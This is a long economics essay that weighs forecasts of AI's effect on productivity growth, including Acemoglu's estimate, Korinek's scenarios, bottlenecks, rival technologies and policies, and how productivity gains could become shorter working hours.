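Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks exposed to AI now looks too low. It comes from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of what language models could do in 2023, before AI agents could carry out long projects. The best agent can now match human professionals on about two in five projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The 23% figure for profitability comes from a study of computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, so it is only a rough guide to language models. A bakery that wanted a camera to check its ingredients might have had to pay for a custom system, and few small firms could justify the cost. Language models can do many tasks for the price of one subscription, so more of the exposed tasks should be worth automating.

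In 2024, Acemoglu forecast that AI would cut costs in 4.6% of tasks by 2034. AI use may already have passed that level, since generative AI is involved in about 6% of US working hours. The two figures measure different things, because a worker can use AI for an hour without saving any time, but the comparison makes his forecast look low.

In his July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers?*, Acemoglu still expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. He said in an October 2026 interview, cited in a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected but that firms were still slow to use them in production. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for the second point, finding that adoption is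 growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Acemoglu's estimate of the cost saving from AI has held up better than his other inputs. Most workplace experiments find that AI raises output per hour by 15 to 30%, which is equivalent to a labor cost saving of 13 to 23%. His estimate of 27% is already above that range, although the experiments mostly tested older models.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tries to allow for better models. It measures how much faster people complete consulting, data analysis and management tasks as models improve, and projects an average productivity boost of 175% on affected tasks over the decade. Using a version of Acemoglu's method, it forecasts that productivity will be 20% higher in ten years. Acemoglu's formula uses the cost saving, which is smaller than the productivity boost. Someone with a 175% boost works 2.75 times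 as fast, which saves 64% of the time. A forecast that puts the boost into the formula in place of the saving will be too high.

The table below updates Acemoglu's estimate one input at a time, as an illustration rather than a forecast. The 50% adoption rate is near the top of the OECD's range for 2034, and the 40% exposure is Arnon's estimate. The 40% saving is a guess about what current and future models could achieve, since workplace experiments have not yet found an average saving that large.

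| Inputs | Exposed | Automated | Saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| With higher adoption | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| With a higher saving as well | 20% | 50% | 40% | 2.1% |
| With higher exposure as well | 40% | 50% | 40% | 4.3% |

With all three changes, AI would add about 0.4 points a year to TFP growth and 0.7 to labour productivity growth. That is more than six times Acemoglu's estimate, but it falls short of a productivity boom. If half of the saving on tasks failed to raise firms' productivity, as happened with much of the time saved at Alibaba, AI would add less than 0.4 points a year to labour productivity growth. Acemoglu's number is probably too low, but his formula produces a boom only with generous inputs.

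### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. It would include the savings of a company that uses AI to translate contracts at half the price, but not the value of a hearing aid that translates conversations as they happen, because the hearing aid replaces no earlier cost. Arnon warns that his projection leaves out new products and better quality for the same reason.

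Acemoglu's forecast also leaves out new tasks for workers, which he thinks matter most. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he said that large productivity gains from automation are possible but harder to get than people assume, since a small improvement may not cover the cost of fitting AI into a business. He expects more from AI that helps people do things they could not do before, and compared this to podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news. His low forecast is therefore partly a judgement about the kind of AI that companies are building. Some new uses, such as manipulative advertising, could also raise GDP while making people worse off.

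The third omission is faster research. In 2023, the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek published an optimistic forecast that included it. If AI made cognitive workers 30% more productive, and their work made up 60% of the economy, output would rise by 18% over ten years. The economists also expected these workers to innovate faster, and assumed this would add a further percentage point to annual growth. With both effects, output would nearly double in 20 years, compared with a rise of about a third under the official projection.

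In the newer model by Korinek and colleagues, the effect from research is much smaller, at least by 2030. They assume that research receives a fixed share of GDP, so AI increases research only as much as it increases GDP. If GDP is 5% higher, yearly TFP growth rises from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas would be only 0.6% larger in 2030 than without AI, though the extra research would eventually raise it by about 10%.

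They say this is probably an underestimate, because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. It also assumes that the amount of research depends on the budget. If AI lets a laboratory do twice as much research with the same money, as may already be happening in AI development, the effect would be larger. But new ideas take time to reach the rest of the economy, so research is unlikely to change the forecasts for 2030 much and matters more for the decades after that.

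### If AI replaces most labour

The far higher forecasts start from the idea that a shortage of workers limits growth. A firm can buy a second computer for every accountant, but it won't get twice as many accounts. If machines could do the accountant's whole job, each new machine would add as much output as the last one. An economy could then grow as fast as it could build machines:

growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

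Korinek and colleagues assume that the US capital stock is worth 3.5 years of GDP and that 5% of it wears out each year. If output grows by 2% a year, the country must invest about 25% of it to keep capital growing as fast as output. If it invested 50% instead, capital would at first grow by about 9% a year (0.50 ÷ 3.5 − 0.05), but output would grow more slowly because there would be too few people to use the new machines. If the machines needed no workers, output would also grow by 9% a year for as long as the investment continued. If each dollar of machinery also became twice as productive, growth would rise to 24%.

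Better technology can add to this process, because a larger economy can afford more AI researchers, who improve the machines and so enlarge the economy further. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years.

Cunningham summarises two models of this kind. In one, by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI learns to do all work within 20 years. Growth rises to about 18% a year, and wages eventually fall by about 85% because people have to compete with cheap machines. The other, GATE, from the research organisation Epoch, predicts that the world economy will be growing by 30% a year by 2035. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not expect growth that fast over the next ten years.

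The extreme scenario in Korinek and colleagues is less dramatic but arrives sooner. In it, AI does 30% of all work by 2030 and cuts the cost of that work by more than half. GDP ends up 32% higher than it would have been without AI and is growing by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Unemployment reaches nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

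GDP rises by much more than TFP in these scenarios. TFP rises by only 13.4% in the extreme scenario, and in the middle one it rises by 3.1% and GDP by 8.3%. This is mostly because machines take over work from people, who then move to other jobs, so the economy uses much more capital. The middle scenario would add about 1.3 points a year to GDP growth over six years, fast enough for a productivity boom if that pace continued.

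Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is. They find that the three scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so ordinary growth in 2026 does not rule out the extreme one. But in the extreme scenario, AI would have to go from helping with about 6% of working hours to doing 30% of all work in under four years, far faster than firms have adopted any earlier general-purpose technology.

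### Bottlenecks

Critics of forecasts of explosive growth reply that when activities depend on one another, the slowest one limits total output. Free architectural drawings, for example, don't help a bricklayer lay bricks any faster. As AI makes some activities cheap, people spend a larger share of their income on whatever is still expensive, and further progress in the cheap activities adds less and less to growth.

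How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily people can replace one activity with another. If σ is 0, the economy needs every activity in fixed proportions. If σ is 1, people always spend the same share of their income on each activity, however cheap it becomes. Suppose AI takes over activities that make up a share s of spending and reduces their cost to a fraction c of what it was. For values of σ other than 1, productivity is then multiplied by:

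[s × c^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

The table shows the result if AI cuts the cost of these activities by 99% and the rest of the economy does not improve.

| Share of spending that AI takes over | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 4.0 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 4.7 times | 15.8 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 27.7 times | 63.1 times |

Korinek and colleagues use a σ of 0.5. At that value, productivity would rise by a factor of 1.9 if AI took over activities that make up 30% of spending. Making those activities free would raise that factor only to 2.0, because people would already be spending just 4% of their income on them.

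Bottlenecks make little difference to small forecasts. In the middle scenario, the simple formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2%, and the exact calculation gives 2.9%. So Acemoglu's low estimate comes from his inputs, not from bottlenecks.

The table also shows that a boom is possible despite bottlenecks. A 1.9-fold rise in productivity over 20 years would add more than three percentage points a year to growth. With 90% of spending automated, the extra growth would be about 18 points a year, as high as in the explosive forecasts. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong only while a large part of the economy still depends on people.

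Much of that part is physical work, such as nursing, plumbing and construction. Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. If robots eventually did this work too, the remaining bottlenecks would be natural resources, regulation and services that people want from a person. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek describes a fast-growing machine economy alongside a human one, in which the "human touch" is the scarce input.

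The value of σ is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues took theirs from a study of three broad groups of occupations, and other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The value could also change, since patients who insist on a human doctor today might accept an AI doctor if it were much cheaper. That would weaken the bottleneck, but probably over decades.

### What economists and forecasters expect

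Most economists expect AI to raise growth, but not explosively. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, reported by Huxiu (2026), 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI in the next ten years. Respondents were not asked to put a number on the gain.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records of prediction, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical economist expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, both in the five years to 2030 and in the five years to 2050. Government and private forecasters usually expect about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

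The survey also asked how fast the economy would grow under three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical work, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s under this scenario was 3.5% a year, with a range from 1% to 7%. The AI experts' median was 5.3%. Both medians are far below the 18% or 30% in the explosive models.

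These forecasts are for GDP, and productivity could grow faster. In the rapid case, economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. That alone would reduce the number of workers by about half a percent a year, so output per worker would have to grow faster for GDP to grow by 3.5%. Productivity growth would then probably be high enough, compared with their main forecast, to count as a boom.

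Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, perhaps because it took eight hours on average. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, although adjusting for experience and location made little difference. The survey closed before most of the AI advances of 2026, so the same people might now think rapid progress more likely.

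The public may be more optimistic about the near future. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. When they put the median answers into their model, it gave a 2030 GDP about 8% higher than it would be without AI. The respondents did not forecast GDP themselves, and few would have known what their answers implied for it.

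Economists also disagree about why their forecasts differ. Cunningham has argued that they disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and broadly agree on the economics. But Karger and colleagues found that, in long-run forecasts, more of the disagreement came from how much growth experts expected at a given level of AI progress than from how fast they expected AI to improve. Better AI models alone are therefore unlikely to settle the argument. Evidence on how quickly firms adopt capable AI, and on which kinds of work remain scarce when they do, would help more.

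## Whether AI is the strongest candidate for a productivity boom

AI is probably the strongest candidate for a productivity boom in the next decade, because it affects more of the economy than most other new technologies and firms can already use it. How far it leads is hard to judge, since economists have measured AI's potential far more carefully than that of the other candidates. Some of those candidates also depend on AI.

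A fair comparison counts the percentage points that each candidate would add to annual labour productivity growth over the next ten years. Labour productivity is a better measure than GDP here because some policies raise GDP without raising output per hour. The ten-year limit matters because a technology still in the laboratory could have a large effect by 2060 but none by 2036. Only additional growth counts, so better education, which already supports growth, could start a boom only by contributing more than it does now.

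### The case from software and other intangibles

Bontadini and colleagues make the best quantitative case for AI. They argue that it works mainly through software and other intangible capital, which already make up a large part of the economy. Software is about 4% of GDP in some countries, a share that steam took a century to reach. Research, design, marketing and business processes bring the total for intangible capital to 10–15%.

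Their model divides the economy into a sector that makes commercial knowledge and a sector that uses it. A company that develops facial recognition software belongs to the first, and an airport that checks passengers with it belongs to the second. Many firms do both. A car maker, for example, makes knowledge in its design office and uses it on its assembly line.

AI can raise growth in both sectors. It helps designers and programmers produce more with the same resources, which raises total factor productivity (TFP) in the sector that makes knowledge. Software and designs then become cheaper, so other firms buy more of them, which is a form of capital deepening. The knowledge sector also uses its own products, and software companies' use of software accounted for about a third of the recent gain from added software capital.

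Bontadini and colleagues first applied this method to recent US growth, counting only software and the research that goes into it.

| | 2012–17 | 2017–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth (% a year) | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Points contributed by software | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| TFP growth in software industries (% a year) | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| TFP growth in the whole business sector (% a year) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Software capital's share of income | 4.9% | 6.9% |

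In 2017–24, rising TFP in the software industries added nearly 0.4 percentage points a year to national growth, and firms' greater use of software added almost 0.7. Together they accounted for half of US labour productivity growth.

The forecast extends the calculation to all intangible capital:

added growth = (share × advantage) + (share × advantage ÷ labour's share of income)

The share is the part of the economy that makes knowledge, and the advantage is how much more AI speeds up TFP growth there than elsewhere. For the United States, Bontadini and colleagues use a share of 15% and an advantage of 2.5 points. With labour earning 60% of income, the first term is 0.375 and the second is 0.625, for a total of one point a year. For Europe, they use 10% and one point, which gives about 0.3 points a year. The European figure leaves out robots, which European factories use more than American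 ones.

The 2.5-point advantage comes from data on software. TFP in the software industries grew 2.1 points a year faster than in the overall business sector in 2012–17, and 4.7 points faster in 2017–24. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the increase to generative AI and make the large assumption that marketing, design and other research will improve by as much. If only software improved at that pace, and it made up 5% of the economy, AI would add about 0.33 points a year. Part of the projected gain is already in the current growth rate, because software had reached the faster pace by 2024. The model also gives no date for the full effect.

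### Whether software's gains come from AI

The main objection is that software is not the same as AI. Firms moved their records to cloud computing after 2017, and during the pandemic they bought tools for video calls and online sales. None of this required generative AI, and ChatGPT existed for only about two of the seven years. The official data also count newspaper publishers and data storage companies among the "software industries."

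Bontadini and colleagues accept that showing AI caused the acceleration would take more research, but they give several reasons for using software as a guide. AI has changed how programmers make software. Modern systems learn their rules from data, unlike the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which followed rules that people had written by hand. The cost of training AI models appears in the statistics as software research, which made up 45% of US business research spending in 2022. Most tasks that AI could speed up also need extra software built around a model, so firms that adopt AI will record much of their spending as software.

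These are good reasons to expect AI's gains to appear under software, but they don't show that software's past gains came from AI. Software was already adding 0.4 points a year before 2017, so AI can account for at most the 0.6 points that came afterwards. If AI caused half of the speed-up in software's TFP growth, the advantage in the forecast would be 1.25 points instead of 2.5, and AI would add half a point a year in the long run. That is close to the middle of the task-based estimates, which use a different method.

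### Other technologies

A productivity boom requires an extra 0.6% of TFP growth a year. By Hulten's theorem, a technology can supply this if its costs fall each year by roughly 0.6% divided by its share of the economy. The shares below for knowledge, software and steam come from Bontadini and colleagues. Those for energy and health care are round numbers close to recent US spending.

| Activity | Share of the economy | Extra yearly fall in costs needed for a boom |
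|---|---|---|
| Health care | 18% | 3% |
| Making knowledge of all kinds | 15% | 4% |
| Software industries | 6.3% | 10% |
| Energy | 6% | 10% |
| Steam engines, Britain, 1830–60 | 3.4% | 18% |
| Steam engines, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.2% | impossible |

The calculation assumes that each share stays constant as costs fall. It slightly understates the contribution of knowledge, because knowledge is a form of capital and firms accumulate more of it when it gets cheaper. This is why Bontadini and colleagues reach one point a year with an advantage of only 2.5 points.

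Cheap clean energy is a serious rival to AI. If the cost of energy fell by half in ten years, TFP would rise by 3%, and labour productivity would grow about 0.5 percentage points a year faster. That is as much as AI would add in many of the forecasts. Halving the whole energy bill would be difficult, however. Solar panels have become cheaper very quickly, but households and firms also pay for power lines, petrol, gas pipelines and back-up supplies. The calculation leaves out new industries that cheap energy could make possible, such as large-scale desalination. It also leaves out cleaner air and a more stable climate, which would be valuable even if they added little to measured output.

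Biotechnology may do more for people than AI and still add less to productivity growth by 2036, even though health care has the largest share in the table. New treatments often help patients without lowering costs. A drug that adds five healthy years to a patient's life may cost more than the one it replaces, and productivity statistics capture little of the benefit. A cheap cure for a common chronic disease would reduce spending, but it would first have to get through years of trials.

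Quantum computers, which use the behaviour of very small particles to do certain calculations much faster, are at an earlier stage. They may help chemists simulate molecules, but few firms have a use for them yet. If they came to account for 0.1% of national income, as steam engines did in the late eighteenth century, and their stock grew by 50% a year, they would add 0.05 percentage points to annual growth. They could matter sooner as a research tool if they led to better batteries or fertilisers, but those products would also take time to spread.

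Robots could affect more work than software does, because most jobs still involve the physical world, as ITIF points out. But the robots that could do much of this work need AI to see and to plan their movements. Bontadini and colleagues count the development of a robot's "brain" as software research. Advanced robotics is therefore better understood as one way AI could exceed the forecasts than as a rival to AI.

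Automating a physical task also doesn't always save labour. ITIF gives the example of a self-driving school bus. Few parents would put an eight-year-old on it without an adult, so the school would still need to pay someone to ride along. In other cases the saving is small. Safer cars would need fewer repairs, which could free many of the 176,000 people who work in US body shops for other jobs. Those 176,000 are only about 0.1% of American workers, so even if all of them moved to jobs of average productivity, output would rise by about 0.1% in total.

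ITIF compares this kind of narrow gain with a much broader one, citing an MIT report which found that AI could automate 11.7% of the labour market. If firms automated all of that over ten years, and the people they no longer needed found equally productive work, it would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, enough for a boom. By the same arithmetic, Acemoglu's forecast of less than 5% implies at most half a point a year.

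Biotechnology depends on AI less than robotics does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2, for example, cut the time needed to predict a protein's shape from months to minutes, but the trials that follow are no shorter. Energy mostly supports AI rather than depending on it, because AI needs large amounts of electricity and cheaper power would make it less expensive to run.

### Education, immigration and other policies

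A productivity boom could come from policy rather than a new technology. Governments could improve education, let more people move to productive cities, admit more skilled immigrants or make markets more competitive.

Education raises productivity reliably but slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the skills and experience of the US workforce improved by 0.6% in 2025. To add a point to productivity growth, they would have to improve by about 2.3% a year. They improved by 2.8% in 2020, but only because firms laid off less skilled workers, and they fell by 0.8% the next year as the economy reopened. Schools can't produce such a change quickly because only about one worker in forty is new each year. If every new worker were 20% more productive than the one they replaced, the workforce average would rise by 0.5% a year, which would add 0.3 points to productivity growth.

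Land-use reform would let cities build more homes, so more people could afford to live near well-paid jobs. If 5% of workers moved and each produced 20% more per hour, national output per hour would rise by 1%, or 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. For a boom, half the workforce would have to move. Construction is also slow, so much of the gain would come late.

Immigration mainly raises hours worked. Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, calculates that US economic growth fell from 3.2% a year in 1970–2006 to 1.4% in 2006–16, and that slower productivity growth accounts for only half of the fall. More immigrants could make up some of the rest by adding hours. They might slightly lower output per hour at first, because more workers would share the same machines and buildings. Scientists and company founders are an exception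 because their ideas can make other people more productive, but this effect takes longer to appear.

Competition is the strongest of these rivals because it affects every industry. *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) attributes America's lead in productivity partly to how easily new firms enter markets and how easily workers and money move to better uses. This movement has slowed in recent decades. The paper cites research showing that the leading firms keep improving while others fail to catch up.

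Productivity could rise a lot if weaker firms caught up with stronger ones. If half of all workers were at firms producing $100 per hour of work and half were at firms producing $70, closing a third of the gap would raise average output from $85 to $90 an hour, or by about 6%. Over ten years, that would add nearly 0.6 points a year to growth without any new invention. But competition authorities can block mergers, not make badly run firms copy better ones, and governments know much less about how to narrow the gap than about how to build houses or admit immigrants.

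Competition also helps AI to spread, since firms that fear losing customers have more reason to reorganise. So a government that wanted AI to raise productivity would probably want stronger competition too, and it would be hard to tell afterwards which had caused the gain.

### Replacing the gains from older digital tools

Baily and colleagues point out that AI's contribution to productivity growth won't all be extra, because it first has to make up for any growth lost as the effect of older digital tools fades.

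Suppose productivity is growing by 2.2% a year and older digital tools supply 0.5 points of that. If their contribution halves over the next decade while AI's rises by 0.5 points, growth will rise by only 0.25 points, to 2.45%, because the decline in older tools offsets half of AI's gain. AI's contribution would have to rise by 1.25 points to lift growth by a full point.

Software as a whole contributed more after 2017 than before in the data of Bontadini and colleagues, so there is no clear sign of fading. But AI could have grown quickly enough to hide a decline in older software. Either explanation for software's recent gains is a problem for the optimistic case. If AI caused most of them, older software was contributing less than before, and AI has already been filling the gap. If older software caused most of them, there is less evidence that AI can deliver gains on that scale.

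ITIF has modest expectations for this reason. It thinks US productivity growth probably slowed from 2.3% a year in 1947–2007 to 1.6% afterwards because the last digital wave faded. If AI is a general-purpose technology, ITIF expects it to bring growth closer to 2.3% again. A full recovery from 1.6% would add 0.7 points a year, which would be welcome but short of a boom. Growth is currently about 2.2%, so the gain from today's rate would be only about 0.1 points.

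### Gordon's doubts and his bet

Robert Gordon has long argued that the great inventions of the late nineteenth century, such as electric light, running water and the internal combustion engine, changed life in ways that later inventions can't match, because gains like bringing running water into a house can happen only once. *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021) summarises his view that the slow growth of recent decades is not temporary and that long-term growth may be coming to an end, returning us to something like the period before 1800, when there was little of it.

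Gordon also describes several "headwinds" that would hold back living standards even if invention continued at its usual pace. They include an ageing population, slower progress in education, rising inequality and government debt. In the 2010s he forecast that US productivity would grow by 1.3% a year but output per person by only 0.9%.

Most of the headwinds are compatible with a productivity boom. Ageing reduces the share of people who work, while inequality and debt reduce how much of the gain most households keep. Weaker education is the only headwind that directly slows growth in output per hour, and by the earlier arithmetic it could not cancel a large gain from AI within a decade. Only Gordon's argument about inventions conflicts with the case for AI. It is less convincing now that AI is solving famous problems in mathematics, although such discoveries may not change daily life as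 much as running water did.

Erik Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Gordon on this question. As *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* explains, Brynjolfsson wins if US private nonfarm business productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought this unlikely because growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. (The Bureau's higher figure of 1.5% covers 2007–19, which includes the recession.)

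Brynjolfsson is ahead. Allwork.Space's *U.S. Productivity Slows to 1.8% While Labor Costs Jump* (2026) puts productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector at 2.1% a year between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025. To win, he now needs growth to average only about 1.35% over the last four years, and productivity grew by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Gordon could still win if growth fell back to 1.1% a year throughout 2026–29, which would bring the ten-year average down to about 1.7%, but that now looks unlikely.

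A win for Brynjolfsson would count against Gordon's pessimism, but it would be weak evidence about the effect of generative AI. The bet's threshold of 1.8% is well below the 2.5% that would make a boom, and its terms don't require AI to be the cause. Part of Brynjolfsson's lead dates from the pandemic, when Gordon himself expected a small gain as firms moved more work online. Daniel Rock, who developed the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and Syverson, thinks Brynjolfsson will win. But he thinks the AI now visible in the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up.

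Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, which he took as a sign that firms had begun to benefit from their earlier investments (Fortune, 2026). He also said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. The official figure for 2025 is now 2.3%.

### Why the strongest candidate could still fail

The United States has had only one short burst of fast productivity growth since the slowdown of the 1970s, according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). One boom in about five decades suggests a starting estimate of roughly a one-in-five chance of a boom in any given decade. AI is a good reason to raise that estimate, but it can be the strongest candidate for a boom without making one likely.

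Someone can rank AI as the most likely cause of a productivity boom and still think it probably won't cause one. Suppose, using invented percentages, that AI has a 30% chance of causing a boom within ten years, and that cheap energy, biotechnology and stronger competition each have a 5% chance. AI is then six times as likely to cause a boom as any of the others, but if the chances are independent, there is still a 60% chance that none of the four does (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95).

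The candidates can also succeed together. If AI added 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, cheaper energy 0.2 and faster spread of good business methods 0.3, growth would rise by a full point even though none of them had produced a boom alone. This is a more plausible route than AI alone, since steam, electricity and computers also fell short by themselves. Baily and colleagues are similarly cautious in their paper on policy. They think AI could become the main source of productivity growth if it develops as some people expect, and could "sustain or even accelerate" growth, but they are not certain that it will.

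Even if AI is a strong candidate for a productivity boom, governments can lose money by treating the boom as certain. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares Congress's official budget forecasts, for the first time adjusted its main forecast for AI's effect on productivity. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that the government is now relying on the expected gains to offset the cost of trade barriers and limits on immigration. If the gains are smaller than expected, both policies will cost more than the forecast implies.

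## How productivity gains become leisure

The last premise of the case for AI is that productivity gains are the main route to more leisure, better health and more education. Of the three, productivity gains lead most directly to leisure, because a more productive society can work less. Over the past 150 years, people in rich countries have taken very roughly a fifth of their productivity gains as shorter hours and the rest as income. But the split varies widely between countries, and workers can choose shorter hours only if the gains reach their pay.

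### Two opposite effects of higher pay

Suppose a technician works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, and her pay rises to $25. She could now earn her old $800 in 32 hours. Because she is richer, she may want more free time, which economists call the income effect. But each free hour now costs her $25 in lost pay instead of $20, which gives her a reason to work more (the substitution effect). If she cuts her week to 38 hours and earns $950, the income effect was stronger.

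Most economic models assume that the two effects cancel out, so that hours stay the same however rich people become. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, propose a model in which the income effect is slightly stronger. If pay keeps up with productivity, then:

hours worked = a constant × (output per hour)^(−ν)

The two effects cancel when ν is 0. When ν is 0.2, a 1% rise in output per hour reduces hours by about 0.2%.

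If ν is 0.2 and productivity grows by 2% a year, hours fall by 0.4% a year. After 25 years, a 40-hour week shrinks to about 36 hours (40 × 0.996^25), while output per hour rises by 64% and weekly pay by 48%. Workers could have kept their original pay by working a little over 24 hours a week, so they have taken most of the gain as income.

By the same formula, a productivity boom that left output per hour about 10% higher after ten years might shorten a 40-hour week by about 45 minutes.

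### The long-run record

Boppart and Krusell collected several measures of working hours, and nearly all of them fall.

| Who the figures cover | Period | Average yearly fall in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 25 countries, per person | 1870–1998 | 0.5% |
| The same countries, per person | 1950–1998 | 0.4% |
| United States, per person aged 14 and over | 1900–2005 | 0.3% |
| United States, per person aged 15–64 | 1950–2013 | no clear trend |
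| United States, per worker | 1830–2015 | 0.3% |
| United States, per worker | 1970–2015 | 0.2% |

US working hours per person stayed level after 1950 mainly because more women took paid jobs, even as the average worker's week kept getting shorter. Longer schooling explains little of the earlier fall in hours, since it added less than two hours a week to the average American's time in education between 1900 and 2005.

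The earliest figures on working hours for most countries are extrapolations. Boppart and Krusell designed their model to fit the decline in hours, so the fit doesn't prove that higher pay caused the decline. Unions and laws limiting the working day spread over the same period and may explain part of it.

Adults also work fewer hours in richer countries. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) uses household surveys from 48 countries that measure hours in the same way. Adults in the poorest third of countries worked an average of 28.5 hours a week, compared with 18.9 in the richest third. Hours per adult were about 10% lower where output per hour was twice as high.

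These averages include adults without jobs, and about three-quarters of the gap exists because a smaller share of adults in rich countries work. Much of the extra free time therefore goes to students and pensioners, and some goes to people who would rather have a job.

Bick and colleagues also compared individual workers. Across all the countries combined, people with higher hourly wages worked fewer hours. Once they accounted for each person's wage, a country's productivity made little further difference to hours, which suggests that low pay itself keeps hours long in poor countries. But in the richest countries, including the United States, better-paid people work at least as much as others. The income effect may therefore weaken as countries get richer, or something else may be keeping well-paid people at work.

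### Keynes's 15-hour week

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards would be four to eight times as high and people would work about 15 hours a week. Incomes in Britain and the United States have already risen by that much, but hours have not fallen nearly as far as he predicted. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, puts the average American workweek at 38 hours in 1950 and 34 today. Boppart and Krusell think Keynes was right about the direction of change but "wildly off" about its size.

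For both of Keynes's forecasts to come true, people would have had to produce 12 to 24 times as much per hour, because they would have been earning four to eight times as much in a 15-hour week, about a third of the normal working week at the time. He also overestimated how much of the gain people would take as leisure. If ν is 0.2, even an eightfold rise in output per hour cuts hours by only about a third.

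Keynes expected people to lose interest in earning more once they had met their basic needs. He recognised that the wish to be better off than others might have no limit, but he gave it little weight. He also could not have known how many new things people would want to buy, such as foreign holidays and hip replacements.

Business leaders now make similar forecasts about AI. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, expects a workweek of three and a half to four days within a few decades. If the historical pattern holds, a four-day week would take about 56 years with productivity growth of 2% a year, and about 38 years with 3%. For Dimon's forecast to come true, either productivity would have to grow very fast or people and firms would have to change how they divide the gains.

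Some firms have already shortened the working week without cutting pay. Schawbel describes a six-month trial in which 33 businesses gave more than 900 workers full pay for 80% of their usual time, and none planned to go back. A firm has to raise output per hour by 25% to produce as much in four days as it did in five. These firms had volunteered, though, so many probably expected to keep up their output.

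### Why American hours stopped falling

In the United States, output per hour doubled between 1950 and 1982 and hours per worker fell by more than 10%, according to the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a left-leaning think tank. Output per hour doubled again by about 2018, but hours per worker hardly changed. CEPR counts income earned abroad as part of output. In a column for VoxEU, Boppart and Krusell report that hours per person in France and Germany fell by about 1% a year after the Second World War.

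Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that taxes explain most of the gap in working hours between America and Europe. If the tax on an extra hour's pay rises from 30% to 50%, a worker who takes that hour off gives up only 50% of her hourly wage instead of 70%. If the government returns the money as benefits and services, people are not much poorer on average, so they have little need to work more to make up for lost income. The timing fits, since the United States cut taxes in the 1980s. But Prescott's result requires people to respond to taxes much more strongly than most studies of individual workers find, and Scandinavia has both high taxes and high employment.

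Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote gave more weight to unions and labour law in a 2005 study. The law alone can have a large effect. European Union rules guarantee at least four weeks of paid leave a year, equivalent to about three hours off every 40-hour week. The United States has no such rule, and CEPR says a quarter of its workers get no paid holiday. Time off is also worth more when friends and family have it too, so a law or union agreement can help by giving people August off together, which few could arrange on their own.

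Tastes may differ, but hours in America and Europe were much closer in the early 1970s, so a lasting difference in national character can't explain the gap by itself. Competition for status is another possible cause. If two families want the same house near a good school, each can work longer to outbid the other, and the price rises without either of them gaining. Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park found in 2005 that people work longer in countries with more inequality, as this theory predicts.

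US working hours may also have levelled off because most Americans' pay stopped keeping up with productivity, as Boppart and Krusell suggest. Workers whose wages stagnate have no new income to trade for free time.

### Whether the gains reach workers' pay

CEPR calculates that productivity has doubled since 1982, while production workers' weekly earnings have risen by only 11% after inflation. Weekly earnings leave out benefits such as health insurance, which have become a larger part of pay, but the gap remains when economists include them. Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to the unions, estimated in 2015 that US productivity had grown by 72% since 1973, while the median worker's hourly pay and benefits had grown by only 9%.

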